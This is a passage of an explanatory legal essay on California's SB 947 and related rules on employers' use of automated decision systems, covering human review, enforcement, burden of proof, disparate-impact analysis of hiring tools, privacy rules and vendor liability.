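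Reviewers' willingness to reject an output is harder to measure. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a critical essay on the law, cites a 2018 letter from an Amazon lawyer to federal labor regulators. According to the letter, Amazon's system automatically generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that its system fired people automatically and said supervisors could override it. The Baltimore warehouse in question had about 2,500 full-time workers, and Amazon dismissed roughly 300 for inefficiency in about a year. Those figures don't show how many dismissals supervisors blocked, so they can't establish whether the override had any practical effect.

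The researcher Ben Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which humans rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. He was concerned that rules for fully automated decisions stop applying once a human signs off, even if the human changes nothing.

### The Amsterdam ruling on Uber drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with almost exactly this problem in April 2023, when it ruled on claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. Uber argued that the restriction did not apply because its employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had agreed.

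The appeal court, however, found that Uber had not shown that the employees' part was more than symbolic, and it treated the deactivations as automated decisions despite the human review.

California courts don't have to follow a Dutch ruling on a different law, but its reasoning fits the ban on sole reliance well. If a reviewer at a California warehouse approves 50 dismissals in an hour by clicking through a list of scores, the employer has probably relied solely on the ADS for each one. The reasoning helps Dana less if the reviewer opened the scan records and redid the calculation, because that review was more than symbolic even though it missed the broken scanner.

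### Would training, time and authority help?

Supporters of human review can reply that these problems call for better reviewers, who are trained, given enough time, and allowed to overrule the automated system. This is sensible, but the evidence that it works is patchy.

Training has the weakest support. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, some participants took a test of unconscious racial bias, similar to those used in workplace training, before choosing candidates. Choices that went against common stereotypes rose by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Participants also learned about their own bias, not about how a scoring tool goes wrong. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that experts as well as beginners defer to automated advice, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

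The case for giving reviewers more time is stronger. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about automation when they are handling several tasks at once, as most managers are. Wilson and colleagues chose the four-minute limit to imitate the pressure of real résumé screening, but they did not test whether a longer limit would have produced better choices.

Authority alone isn't enough. The participants in that experiment had complete authority over the final choice, and they followed the AI anyway.

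Giving reviewers better information looks more promising than any of these. Wilson and colleagues review research that found people rely too heavily on AI less often when the task is easy. Checking whether a scanner was online or asking a supervisor what happened that week is much easier than judging whether an employee deserves an 82. An employer that wants reviewers to catch mistakes should probably give them a short list of facts to verify outside the system, which is close to what the independent investigation would have required.

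Authority may still matter more at work than in an experiment, because a reviewer who rejects an output may be contradicting their own boss. SB 947 might offer some protection, since Section 1526 bars retaliation against an employee for any action taken to "assist in any manner the enforcement" of the law. A reviewer punished for refusing to corroborate a bad score could argue that this covers them. The employer would answer that the section protects people who complain or help investigators, not reviewers doing their job.

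## Enforcement, penalties and the burden of proof

Only public officials can bring a case directly under SB 947. The Labor Commissioner, who runs the state's labor standards agency, can investigate an employer, issue a citation or file a civil action. Public prosecutors can also sue. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, these are the state attorney general and local prosecutors.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small next to the cost of defending almost any employment lawsuit. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer at Ogletree Deakins, nevertheless told the Guardian that California's new workplace technology laws "have teeth", as SmarterArticles reported. The strongest enforcement provision in SB 947 is probably the burden of proof, which requires the employer to justify what it did once an official shows that it used an ADS.

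### What the enforcers can do

The Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief before finishing an investigation, to limit the harm or preserve the status quo. That could mean putting a suspended employee back on the schedule for a few months. SB 947 takes the rest of the process from older sections of the Labor Code, mainly those on retaliation and minimum wage. An employer can contest a citation at a hearing and then in court.

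Public prosecutors have their own authority under the Labor Code and do not have to wait for the commissioner to act. An arbitration agreement that keeps an employee out of court does not stop either the commissioner or a prosecutor from suing.

But neither enforcer has to act. The June 4 version required the commissioner to enforce the law, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, but under the final text the commissioner "may" do so. The committee also cited an estimate that administering the bill would probably cost the state at least millions of dollars a year. SB 947 appropriates no money for this, so enforcement will depend on later budgets and on the priorities of whoever holds these offices.

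Violations are also hard to detect. An employee will usually learn about the ADS from the post-use notice, and an employer who skips the human check also has reason to skip the notice. The worst violations may therefore be discovered only if a manager reveals them or an investigator happens to ask about the software.

### Remedies beyond the $500

The commissioner or a prosecutor can ask a court for an injunction, punitive damages, and attorney's fees and costs. An injunction might stop a warehouse's software from sending warnings until a human reviews them.

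The provision on punitive damages is badly drafted. The text on GovBuddy treats them as a form of injunctive relief, which they are not, and refers to an "action for damages" although nothing else in the law gives anyone a right to damages. The June 4 version let workers and their unions sue for the harm a decision had caused, and the same list of remedies applied to those suits. The confusion arose because legislators removed the provision for those suits but kept the list of remedies.

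California courts normally award punitive damages only to a plaintiff who has suffered actual harm and who proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Forgetting to give a notice would fall far short of that standard, but an employer who made up a review would be at much greater risk of punitive damages.

Reinstatement may cost more than any of these. CDF Labor Law lists it among the commissioner's remedies. SB 947 doesn't mention reinstatement, but one of the borrowed sections, 98.7, lets the commissioner order an employer to rehire an unlawfully dismissed employee and repay lost wages. If that power extends to a dismissal that nobody corroborated, an employee who earned $4,000 a month and returned after nine months could recover $36,000 in lost wages, or 72 times the civil penalty. An employer would reply that section 98.7 is mainly about retaliation, and that the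 employee lost nothing if a proper review would have ended in dismissal anyway.

SB 947 also has its own ban on retaliation against employees who use their rights under the law, complain to the commissioner, or cooperate with an investigation. The ban will matter most to people who have received a warning or suspension and still work for the employer, because someone who has already lost the job has less to fear from retaliation. For example, an employer may not move someone to the night shift for requesting a description of the data behind a warning.

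### How the burden of proof shifts

Normally, whoever brings a case has to prove it. Section 1526.1(c) changes this for the rules on sole reliance, corroboration, and dropping outputs that fail the check:

1. The commissioner or prosecutor shows that the employer used an ADS to make the decision. They do not have to show how much weight it carried.
2. The employer must then show either that it did not primarily rely on the ADS or that it complied with sections 1522 and 1524, which contain the review and notice rules.
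3. If the employer can show neither, it loses.

The burden of proof matters because the law does not define "primarily". Suppose attendance software recommends dismissing someone, and the manager later testifies that complaints from coworkers, which nobody wrote down, counted for more. If the evidence was evenly balanced, the employer would lose under SB 947. It would win under the usual rule, which would require the commissioner to prove that the software's recommendation was the main reason.

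The post-use notice also limits which defense an employer can use. The notice must state that the employer primarily relied on an ADS, so an employer who sent one can hardly deny this later and must prove compliance instead. An employer who sent no notice cannot show that it followed the notice rules, so it must prove that the ADS played a minor part. When the degree of reliance is in doubt, the safer course under SB 947 is to do the review and send the notice, even though the notice may help the employee's lawyer in another lawsuit.

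If courts read the compliance defense literally, the employer has to show that it complied with both sections in full. A careful review might then not protect an employer whose notice left out the contact details. A court could decide that such a mistake violates only the notice rule, but the wording lets the commissioner argue that it violates more than that.

The burden of proof stays with the enforcer for the outright bans, for retaliation, and for complaints that concern only the notice or the data description.

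### The stray "deactivation"

A drafting error could weaken the burden rule in termination cases, where it matters most. The burden shifts once someone shows that an ADS "was used to make a disciplinary or deactivation decision". Legislators removed "deactivation" from the rest of the bill but left it here, where the word should be "termination".

An employer could argue that the burden therefore shifts for discipline but not for dismissal. This argument will probably fail, because the same sentence goes on to require the employer to justify its "disciplinary or termination decision", and the reference to termination would be pointless if the burden never shifted in dismissal cases. Many dismissals are also disciplinary. The argument is stronger for a layoff, which is not disciplinary, and employers who ranked staff for a layoff are the most likely to try it. The Legislature could easily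 correct the word before July 2027.

### What records an employer would need

To prove that an ADS played a minor part, an employer needs evidence of what else supported the decision. The best evidence predates the output, such as a customer's complaint or a supervisor's notes from the previous month. A memo written after the commissioner contacts the employer will be much less convincing. Employers should also ask managers whether they consulted a chatbot, because an employer that doesn't know a tool was used will find it hard to prove that the tool had little influence.

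Proving compliance takes a different set of records:

- the reviewer's name and the date of the review, which must come before the decision;
- the data and other evidence the reviewer examined, and the reasons for accepting the output;
- the notice, with the date and language in which the employer sent it;
- any request for a data description, and the answer.

For Dana, the warehouse worker with the broken scanner, the file should include the raw scan records and the reviewer's calculation, because a ticked "reviewed" box doesn't prove that anyone checked the records.

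CDF Labor Law advises employers to make sure they can find and produce each worker's ADS data. Saving a copy of the data as it stood on the day of the decision is also sensible, because many scores change daily and a vendor may overwrite the old ones.

SB 1316, a separate new law that Newsom signed on August 27, bars an employer from introducing records at a Labor Commissioner retaliation hearing if it failed to produce them when the commissioner asked, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026). An employer accused of punishing someone for exercising rights under SB 947 could therefore be unable to use records that support its defense.

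### What 60 dismissals could cost

Suppose a company dismisses 60 people in a year and relies primarily on a software ranking each time. Its civil penalties depend on how many violations each dismissal involves:

| Violations per dismissal | What the employer failed to do | Total for 60 dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| One | Have a human corroborate the ranking | $30,000 |
| Two | Also send the post-use notice | $60,000 |
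| Three | Also answer the employee's request for a data description | $90,000 |

These totals are uncertain because SB 947 does not define a "violation". The employer could argue that a missing review and a missing notice are parts of one failure, which would keep the total at $30,000. If it dismissed all 60 people in a single layoff, it might even argue that it made one decision and owes $500. That second argument seems unlikely to succeed, since the law requires a notice for each affected employee.

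The commissioner could instead count more violations. The notice must contain four pieces of information, and if each omission were a violation, 60 blank notices alone would bring $120,000 in penalties. The text doesn't rule out this way of counting, but it would be aggressive.

Even the highest of these figures is modest for a company that dismisses 60 people a year. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment cited an estimate that running a courtroom for a day costs about $10,500, equal to the penalties for 21 violations. Officials with limited budgets will probably concentrate on large employers and repeated violations, or use the threat of reinstatement and fees to get employers to settle.

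### Whether employees can sue

Lawyers disagree on whether employees can sue under SB 947 itself. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney announced on August 31 that they cannot, but California Employment Law Report told employers in September that "there is a private right of action". After the signing, Robin Feldman, who heads UC Law San Francisco's AI Law & Innovation Institute, told the Guardian that "workers can't sue", as quoted by SmarterArticles.

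The final text names only the commissioner and public prosecutors as enforcers, which supports McNerney and Feldman. California Employment Law Report was probably working from an older version, because it also described bans on predicting workers' beliefs and personality that are not in the final law, and Crowell & Moring confirm that an earlier version let workers sue. GovBuddy's summary makes the same mistake, and the text directly below the summary contradicts it.

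Employees may still sue under other laws. For instance, they can sue for discrimination under FEHA regardless of what SB 947 provides. Three other ways to sue are more closely tied to SB 947, and the argument for each is different.

#### The Private Attorneys General Act

The Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) lets workers sue an employer on behalf of the state, typically over missed breaks or unpaid overtime (He, 2024, *California reforms worker protection law after labor, business deal removes ballot measure*). Businesses had hoped to repeal it by ballot measure but settled for changes. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom presented the changes as a win for both sides in *Governor Newsom signs PAGA reform* (2024).

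Feldman also told the Guardian that "only the government can enforce the laws." PAGA may be an exception because it covers Labor Code civil penalties that the state's labor agency can collect, and SB 947's $500 penalty appears to be one. SB 947 does not exclude PAGA.

Employers will answer that legislators deliberately removed workers' right to sue. They can also point to SB 1444, another law Newsom signed in August, which expressly lets individual employees recover the penalty for willfully misclassifying workers as contractors, and argue that legislators could have written the same into SB 947 if they had wanted it.

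The employees' reply seems stronger. Legislators removed suits for a worker's own damages, but a PAGA plaintiff collects a penalty that belongs to the state. PAGA exists so that workers can collect these penalties without a separate provision in every law.

Even so, a PAGA case over SB 947 alone would not be worth much to the workers. They keep 35% of the penalties, and the state takes the rest. If the company in the example owed $30,000, the 60 workers would share $10,500, or $175 each. PAGA also excludes most violations of notice requirements, so they probably couldn't collect for a missing post-use notice. The burden of proof might not shift, because the rule that shifts it covers proceedings brought "pursuant to this part" and a PAGA suit arguably isn't one. But a losing employer also pays the workers' attorney's fees, and a lawyer already suing over unpaid wages could add an SB 947 claim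 at little extra expense.

#### Dismissal against public policy

California courts let employees sue when a dismissal violates a fundamental public policy set by statute or constitution. The California Supreme Court recognized the claim in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), brought by a man who said he was fired for refusing to help fix gasoline prices. A successful plaintiff can recover lost earnings, damages for emotional distress and sometimes punitive damages, so this claim could cost an employer far more than one under PAGA.

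Someone dismissed on a score alone could argue that SB 947 now forbids that. The employer would respond that SB 947 regulates how employers reach decisions rather than which reasons they may act on, and that legislators chose public enforcement for this new right. Courts could reasonably go either way, but the employer's argument seems somewhat stronger when a proper review would have supported the dismissal.

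A reviewer fired for refusing to corroborate a false score would have a much better claim, because the employer would have punished them for refusing to break the law, much as in *Tameny*. The state's whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation or report one, and they can sue under it themselves.

#### Unfair competition law

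California's unfair competition law lets people sue over business practices that violate other laws, often even when those laws give them no right to sue. Legislators sometimes specify in a bill whether such claims are allowed. According to California Employment Law Report, a bill they passed in 2026 on hotels that host immigration agents allowed these claims, and another that year on monopolies ruled them out. SB 947 does not specify whether they are allowed.

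A private plaintiff who takes this route must have lost money or property and can obtain only restitution and an injunction, not damages. Restitution covers wages an employee has already earned but generally not wages they would have earned after being dismissed. This route is therefore more useful for changing an employer's practices than for compensating dismissed employees.

### Possible federal challenges

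In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court and asked for draft legislation to override them. SB 947 could be a conspicuous target, because no other state bans employers from relying solely on an ADS for discipline and dismissal (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a court that SB 947 conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

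Congress could override SB 947 by statute. It came closest to a general override in 2025, when a budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Congress had passed nothing similar by early December 2026, and pending bills do not change what employers have to do.

In *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), Elon Musk's AI company challenged Colorado's AI law. The case is only loosely relevant to SB 947. The Colorado law, as passed in 2024, imposed duties on companies that develop high-risk AI systems as well as on those that use them. SB 947 regulates employers and does not regulate how developers build their systems, so objections based on a developer's own rights would be weaker against it.

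A narrower challenge, based on the National Labor Relations Act, has firmer support in existing law. The act governs union organizing at most private companies, and the US Supreme Court held in *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959) that states generally may not regulate conduct that the act arguably protects or prohibits. An employer that used an ADS to find and dismiss union organizers would violate the federal act, but it could argue that California may not add its own penalty. If that argument succeeded, it would remove part of SB 947's ban on retaliatory prediction. The corroboration rule is much less vulnerable to this challenge, because it applies to union and nonunion workers alike and resembles the minimum labor standards that the Court has long allowed states to set. SB 947 is severable, so the rest of it would survive if a court struck down one part.

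## Discrimination rules for automated hiring and promotion

The Civil Rights Council's regulations under the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) cover automated hiring and promotion decisions, whether or not a human reviewed them. SB 947's review and notice rules do not cover these decisions.

The regulations mostly explain how existing law applies to new tools. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) gives the example of an advertising system that shows cashier jobs to women and taxi jobs to Black workers.

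### A wider definition of an ADS

The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines an ADS as a computational process that makes a decision, or helps a human make one, about an "employment benefit". That term covers hiring, promotion, pay, dismissal and training that leads to promotion. Unlike SB 947's definition, this one does not require a simplified output, so it also covers software that chooses who sees a job advertisement, searches résumés for particular terms, or analyzes a candidate's voice and facial expressions in a video interview.

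The Council excludes spreadsheets, calculators, databases and similar software from its definition of an ADS, but only if they don't make a decision about an employment benefit. A spreadsheet that just lists applicants' test results is excluded. If a formula in it marks everyone below 70 as rejected, the spreadsheet has arguably made the decision and is an ADS.

The Council's central rule forbids using an ADS or any other "selection criteria" that discriminate, so a biased paper test is as unlawful as a biased algorithm. The Council's definition of an ADS therefore matters mainly for record keeping, and employers have less to gain from disputing it than from disputing SB 947's.

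The regulations apply to employers with five or more employees, counting those outside California, and to state and local governments of any size. Nonprofit religious organizations are generally exempt.

### Proxies and tests that may reveal a disability

The regulations cover proxies, meaning characteristics "closely correlated" with a protected trait, because an employer can discriminate without looking at the trait itself. Graduation year is a proxy for age, and employers generally may not ask applicants for it. A postal code can be a proxy for race.

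*California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, a guide from the law firm Littler (Waddell, Rosenquist et al., 2025), notes that an earlier draft counted any variable correlated with a protected characteristic as a proxy. The final text covers only those "closely" correlated, but doesn't define "closely". Most disputes will probably be about the employer's reasons, because using a proxy is unlawful only if it discriminates and the employer has no defense. For example, years of experience correlate closely with age, but a hospital hiring a chief surgeon can ask about them because the job requires experience.

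Employers may not conduct a medical or psychological examination before offering someone a job. The regulations extend this ban to automated tests, including any puzzle or game likely to elicit information about a disability. A questionnaire that asks how often an applicant feels too anxious to leave the house would very likely qualify. A reaction-time game is harder to classify, because a slow score might come from a tremor, a poor internet connection or a lack of practice. According to Waddell and colleagues, an earlier draft presumed that personality questionnaires and games were medical examinations, but the Council dropped that presumption.

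A game used to test applicants can unlawfully screen out people with disabilities even if it isn't a medical examination. The employer may have to offer an accommodation, such as extra time or a different test. Disabled applicants don't need statistics to show that a test screened them out, so their claims are much easier to start than claims about age or race.

Software that ranks applicants by the hours they can work poses a similar problem because it may rank people lower if they observe a sabbath or need regular medical treatment. If it does, the employer needs a business justification, and the software must let applicants request an accommodation.

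### How a disparate impact claim works

Under FEHA, applicants and employees can file a complaint with the state's Civil Rights Department or obtain a right-to-sue notice and go to court, according to DCI Consulting's *2025 California FEHA Amendments Summary* (2026). They generally have three years to complain and one year to sue after receiving the notice. A successful plaintiff can recover lost pay and damages for emotional distress, without the federal caps on damages, and the employer usually pays the plaintiff's attorney's fees.

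In a disparate treatment claim, the plaintiff has to prove that a protected trait was a substantial motivating factor in the decision, but not that it was the only factor. Software can leave unusually clear evidence that a trait was a factor. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal lawsuit alleging that it had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

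Few employers write a rule like that, so claims about hiring software will more often be for disparate impact. These go through four steps:

1. The applicant identifies a neutral practice, such as a minimum score in an online game.
2. The applicant shows that the practice has an adverse impact, which is a substantial disparity in selection rates that disadvantages a protected group.
3. The employer then has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
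4. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the employer's goals equally well.

The Council's first draft would have made employers prove that no less-discriminatory alternative existed. Waddell and colleagues report that the Council generally removed this burden but kept it in the section on disability.

### An example with 700 applicants

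A company hiring for its call center receives 700 applications. It asks every applicant to play an online game, which scores their memory and speed and advances those above a cutoff.

| Age | Applicants | Advanced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| 40 or over | 300 | 54 | 18% |

The older applicants' rate is 0.60 of the younger applicants' rate (18 ÷ 30). The usual benchmark is the four-fifths guideline in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978 and the Council has adopted. Under that guideline, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The game would have had to advance 72 older applicants, instead of 54, to reach 0.80. The federal guidelines don't apply to age discrimination, but California uses their definition of adverse impact for every trait that FEHA protects.

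The gap could still be luck, so it also has to be compared with what chance would produce. The game advanced 174 of the 700 applicants, or 24.9%. If age made no difference, the gap between the two groups' rates would have a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points:

√(0.249 × 0.751 × (1/400 + 1/300)) ≈ 0.033

The actual gap is 12 points, or about 3.6 standard errors, well above the conventional threshold of 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in 10,000.

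The result could be different with fewer applicants. If the game had advanced 12 of 40 younger applicants and 6 of 30 older ones, the ratio would still be below the guideline, at 0.67, but the gap between the two groups' pass rates would be less than one standard error.

### What the ratio does and does not prove

With 700 applicants, the 0.60 ratio is strong evidence that the game has an adverse impact on older people. Under the Council's age rules, that creates a presumption of discrimination, and the company has to justify using the game.

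The ratio does not prove that the company meant to exclude anyone or that the game is unlawful. If older applicants had advanced at the younger applicants' rate, 90 would have advanced, 36 more than did. But the ratio does not show which 36 of the 246 older applicants rejected by the game would have advanced.

A tool with a selection-rate ratio above 0.80 can still be found discriminatory, because the four-fifths guideline is a rule of thumb and the regulations set no numerical threshold for a "substantial disparity".

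To justify the game, the company has to show that it predicts performance in this job. If the company had tested 200 of its current agents and found that high scorers resolved more calls, that would help a lot. The company's case would be much less convincing if the vendor had only trained the game to find people who play like the current agents. If those agents are mostly young, the game may have learned to pick out young people.

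The applicants might reply that the timer causes the disparity. If an untimed version predicted performance equally well and advanced 27% of older applicants and 30% of younger ones, the ratio would rise to 0.90, and the company would probably lose. Balanced final hiring probably wouldn't be a defense, because in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a race discrimination case, the US Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a test that screened people out along the way.

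The applicants could also invoke a separate, stricter provision on job applications. It treats an ADS that "limits or screens out older applicants" as discriminatory unless age is a bona fide occupational qualification, meaning a genuine requirement of the job. On that reading, proving that the game predicts performance would not be a defense. The company would answer that the rule on neutral practices allows a business necessity defense and expressly covers automated systems. The company seems right, because otherwise that defense would hardly ever apply to automated screening of older applicants.

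### Records and anti-bias testing

Employers must keep application and personnel records for four years, twice as long as the old regulations required. These records include ADS data, which covers the system's inputs and outputs and any data used to customize it for that employer. The call center would have to keep all 700 scores. If the vendor had tuned the game using current agents' results, the call center would also have to keep any of those results it had created or received.

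Once the employer knows of a complaint, it must keep the relevant records, including data on the other candidates for the same job, until the case and any appeals are over.

An earlier draft of the rules would have required vendors to keep records too, but the Council dropped that requirement, as Waddell and colleagues note. An employer that leaves its scores with a vendor may therefore find that they no longer exist when it needs them for its defense.

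Employers must also keep data on the race, sex and national origin of the applicants for each job, separate from the files that decision-makers see. They may collect age for statistical purposes, but this isn't required. Employers can use this data to test their tools for bias.

The regulations encourage such testing but do not require it. Waddell and colleagues list it as a requirement at the top of their guide but later call it "neither necessary nor sufficient", which is closer to the text. The regulations make testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. A court can consider the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the tests, what they found, and how the employer responded.

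Testing is the better choice for an employer that is willing to act on the results. Failing to test is evidence against the employer, and the applicants' expert might be able to calculate the disparity from the employer's records anyway. Testing can also produce evidence against an employer that doesn't act on the results. If the call center had calculated the 0.60 ratio in March and kept using the game until September, the applicants' lawyer would certainly show the jury the calculation. An old test that the vendor ran on other companies' applicants would probably be weak evidence for the employer.

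If a tool screens out women or Black applicants, the employer can change the tool for everyone, but setting a different cutoff for each group would itself be disparate treatment. SB 947's ban on inferring employees' protected status shouldn't often interfere with testing, because self-reported data requires no inference.

### What California regulators did in 2026

In July 2026, PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* reported that state regulators had made clear that discrimination law applies fully to automated tools, while legislators worked on new testing and transparency requirements. In doing so, the regulators warned employers but did not penalize any.

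The racial bias in the headline came from an academic study that appeared 11 months after the rules were approved, so the regulators did not rely on it when they wrote them. The California Civil Rights Council (2024) traced its proposal to an April 2021 hearing at which experts testified about discrimination by algorithms in employment, housing and healthcare.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on how automated hiring tools behave in real use. The researchers obtained about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model trained for each position recommended some of them. The researchers treated the rest as rejected, since employers with thousands of applicants rarely look at people the software doesn't recommend.

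Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio to the white rate is 0.90, above the 0.80 guideline. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, counting only statistically significant ratios below 0.80, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. About 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants' went to positions with adverse impact against their group. The games contained no obvious demographic information, and pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model.

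Combining jobs can hide a disparity like the one at the call center. Suppose the same company also uses the game for a second job, where it advances 100 of 400 younger applicants and 120 of 300 older ones. The combined rates for the two jobs are 27.5% for younger applicants and 29% for older ones, even though older applicants for the call center still advance at a lower rate than younger ones. An employer should therefore test each job separately, and the Council's record rule already requires applicant data by job.

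PYMNTS reported that some 40,000 more applications from "qualified" Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the software had recommended all racial groups at equal rates. That figure matches the study's count of 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants in the affected positions. But the researchers did not measure whether those applicants were qualified or whether the games predicted job performance. Their results cover the first two steps of a disparate impact claim, and the employers might have had a valid defense at the third.

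The data ends in 2022 and includes applicants from many countries, about 60% of whom did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing data made them undercount the affected positions and applicants.

The study also found that among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Discrimination law hardly addresses this pattern, because someone whom the same vendor's models keep rejecting has no FEHA claim unless the rejections are connected to a protected trait.

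### The privacy agency's rules

The Council's regulations contain no general duty to notify applicants about an ADS, although DCI Consulting lists one among their requirements. Applicants may instead get a notice under the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules, which apply when a business uses automated technology to make a significant decision about someone without enough human involvement. Akin Gump's *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology* lists hiring, pay, promotion, demotion, assignment of work, suspension and termination among the employment decisions these rules cover. Independent contractors have the same rights under the rules.

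Littler says the covered businesses are generally mid-sized and large for-profit employers. A business qualifies if its annual revenue exceeds an inflation-adjusted threshold, which was about $26.6 million in 2026. It also qualifies if it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households a year, or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A small company with an ordinary payroll usually won't be covered, though it may well have duties under FEHA and SB 947.

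A covered business has four main duties.

Before using the technology, the business must give people a notice that explains why it uses the technology, how it works, what data affects the output, and how the output leads to a decision. The notice must also tell people about their rights to opt out and to get information. This requirement is much closer to the notice in SB 7, which Newsom vetoed, than to anything in SB 947.

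People can opt out of having the technology make the decision, with wide exceptions. A business need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human who has authority to overturn the decision. For hiring, it also need not offer one if it uses the technology solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers pay and the assignment of work. For promotions and dismissals, only the human-appeal exception applies.

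The privacy rules require a business to explain, on request, the logic of the technology and how it reached its outcome for the person asking. Under SB 947, a dismissed employee can get only a description of their own data, so the privacy rules give more information where they apply.

**Risk assessment.** The business must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits of the processing. This duty can apply even when a human makes the final decision. It covers some profiling of applicants and employees through systematic observation. The National Law Review gives Wi-Fi tracking and video recording as examples.

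All four duties apply if the company is large enough and nobody at the call center looks at the 526 applicants the game screened out. The company would probably rely on the hiring exception to avoid offering an opt-out. That exception applies only if the game doesn't unlawfully discriminate, so if the company can't justify the 0.60 ratio under FEHA, it also loses the exception.

The privacy requirements start on different dates. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses had to begin complying with the risk assessment rules by January 1, 2026, and must submit an attestation and a summary by April 1, 2028. The rules on notice, opt-out and access apply from January 1, 2027. ADP TotalSource's *California's New Rules For Automated Employment Decision Systems* gives January 2026 for all the privacy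 requirements, which is a year too early for the notice, opt-out and access rules.

The three sets of rules overlap, but they differ in whom they cover and who can enforce them:

| | Civil Rights Council regulations | Privacy agency rules | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Five or more employees | For-profit businesses above the thresholds | Any size |
| Main decisions covered | Hiring, promotion, pay, dismissal | Hiring, promotion, pay, assignment of work, dismissal | Discipline and dismissal |
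| Effect of human review | Discrimination is still unlawful | Thorough review removes the notice, opt-out and access duties | Required if the employer relies primarily on an ADS |
| Who can bring a case | Individuals and the Civil Rights Department | The privacy agency and the attorney general | The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While California was adding rules, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025, directing federal agencies to give disparate impact cases less priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal agency for job discrimination, has since shifted its focus to intentional discrimination, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*. The Justice Department concluded that the disparate impact guidelines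 under Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, are unconstitutional. *US federal*, a bulletin from the law firm DLA Piper, still advises employers to keep monitoring for adverse impact.

The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths benchmark. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

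Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and applicants can still sue under it even if the EEOC won't sue for them. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges that it can issue binding regulations under Title VII only on procedure, record keeping and reporting. Rescinding the guidelines therefore changes the agency's advice but not employers' liability under the statute.

FEHA claims are even less exposed to federal policy changes, since they rest on a state statute that federal agencies don't administer. The Council's regulations also cite the guidelines by their 1978 date, so the four-fifths benchmark should remain in use in California after the EEOC drops it. An employer could argue that the benchmark deserves little weight once the agencies that issued it have abandoned it, but would have to persuade a court to disregard the regulations' text.

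State law matters even more for age claims like the one in the example. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, but California's regulations expressly allow such claims under state law.

ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reported in July that the federal administration wants to end the annual workforce demographic reports that large employers file. California requires employers with 100 or more employees to prepare a similar report but lets them use the federal one instead. If the federal report ends, these employers may have to prepare the state's version.

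The Justice Department's constitutional argument is a more serious threat to California's rules. The department argues that disparate impact law conflicts with the guarantee of equal protection because it pushes employers to make decisions by race to keep their numbers balanced. If the Supreme Court agreed, employers would immediately use the same argument against FEHA. The argument would be much weaker against the call center's older applicants, because the Constitution lets governments distinguish by age far more freely than by race.

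## Who is liable for a vendor's tool

The call center in the last example most likely bought its game from a vendor. If older applicants sue over it, the employer and the vendor may each be liable to them. Which company ends up paying depends mostly on the contract between the two. The applicants never signed that contract, so it can't limit what they recover from either company.

### The employer's liability

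An employer can't escape a FEHA claim by blaming its vendor, because the ban on discriminatory systems applies no matter who built them. The call center can't defend against a disparate impact claim by saying that nobody there knew how the game scored people. If the vendor is the employer's agent, the employer is also liable for discrimination the agent commits within the scope of their relationship.

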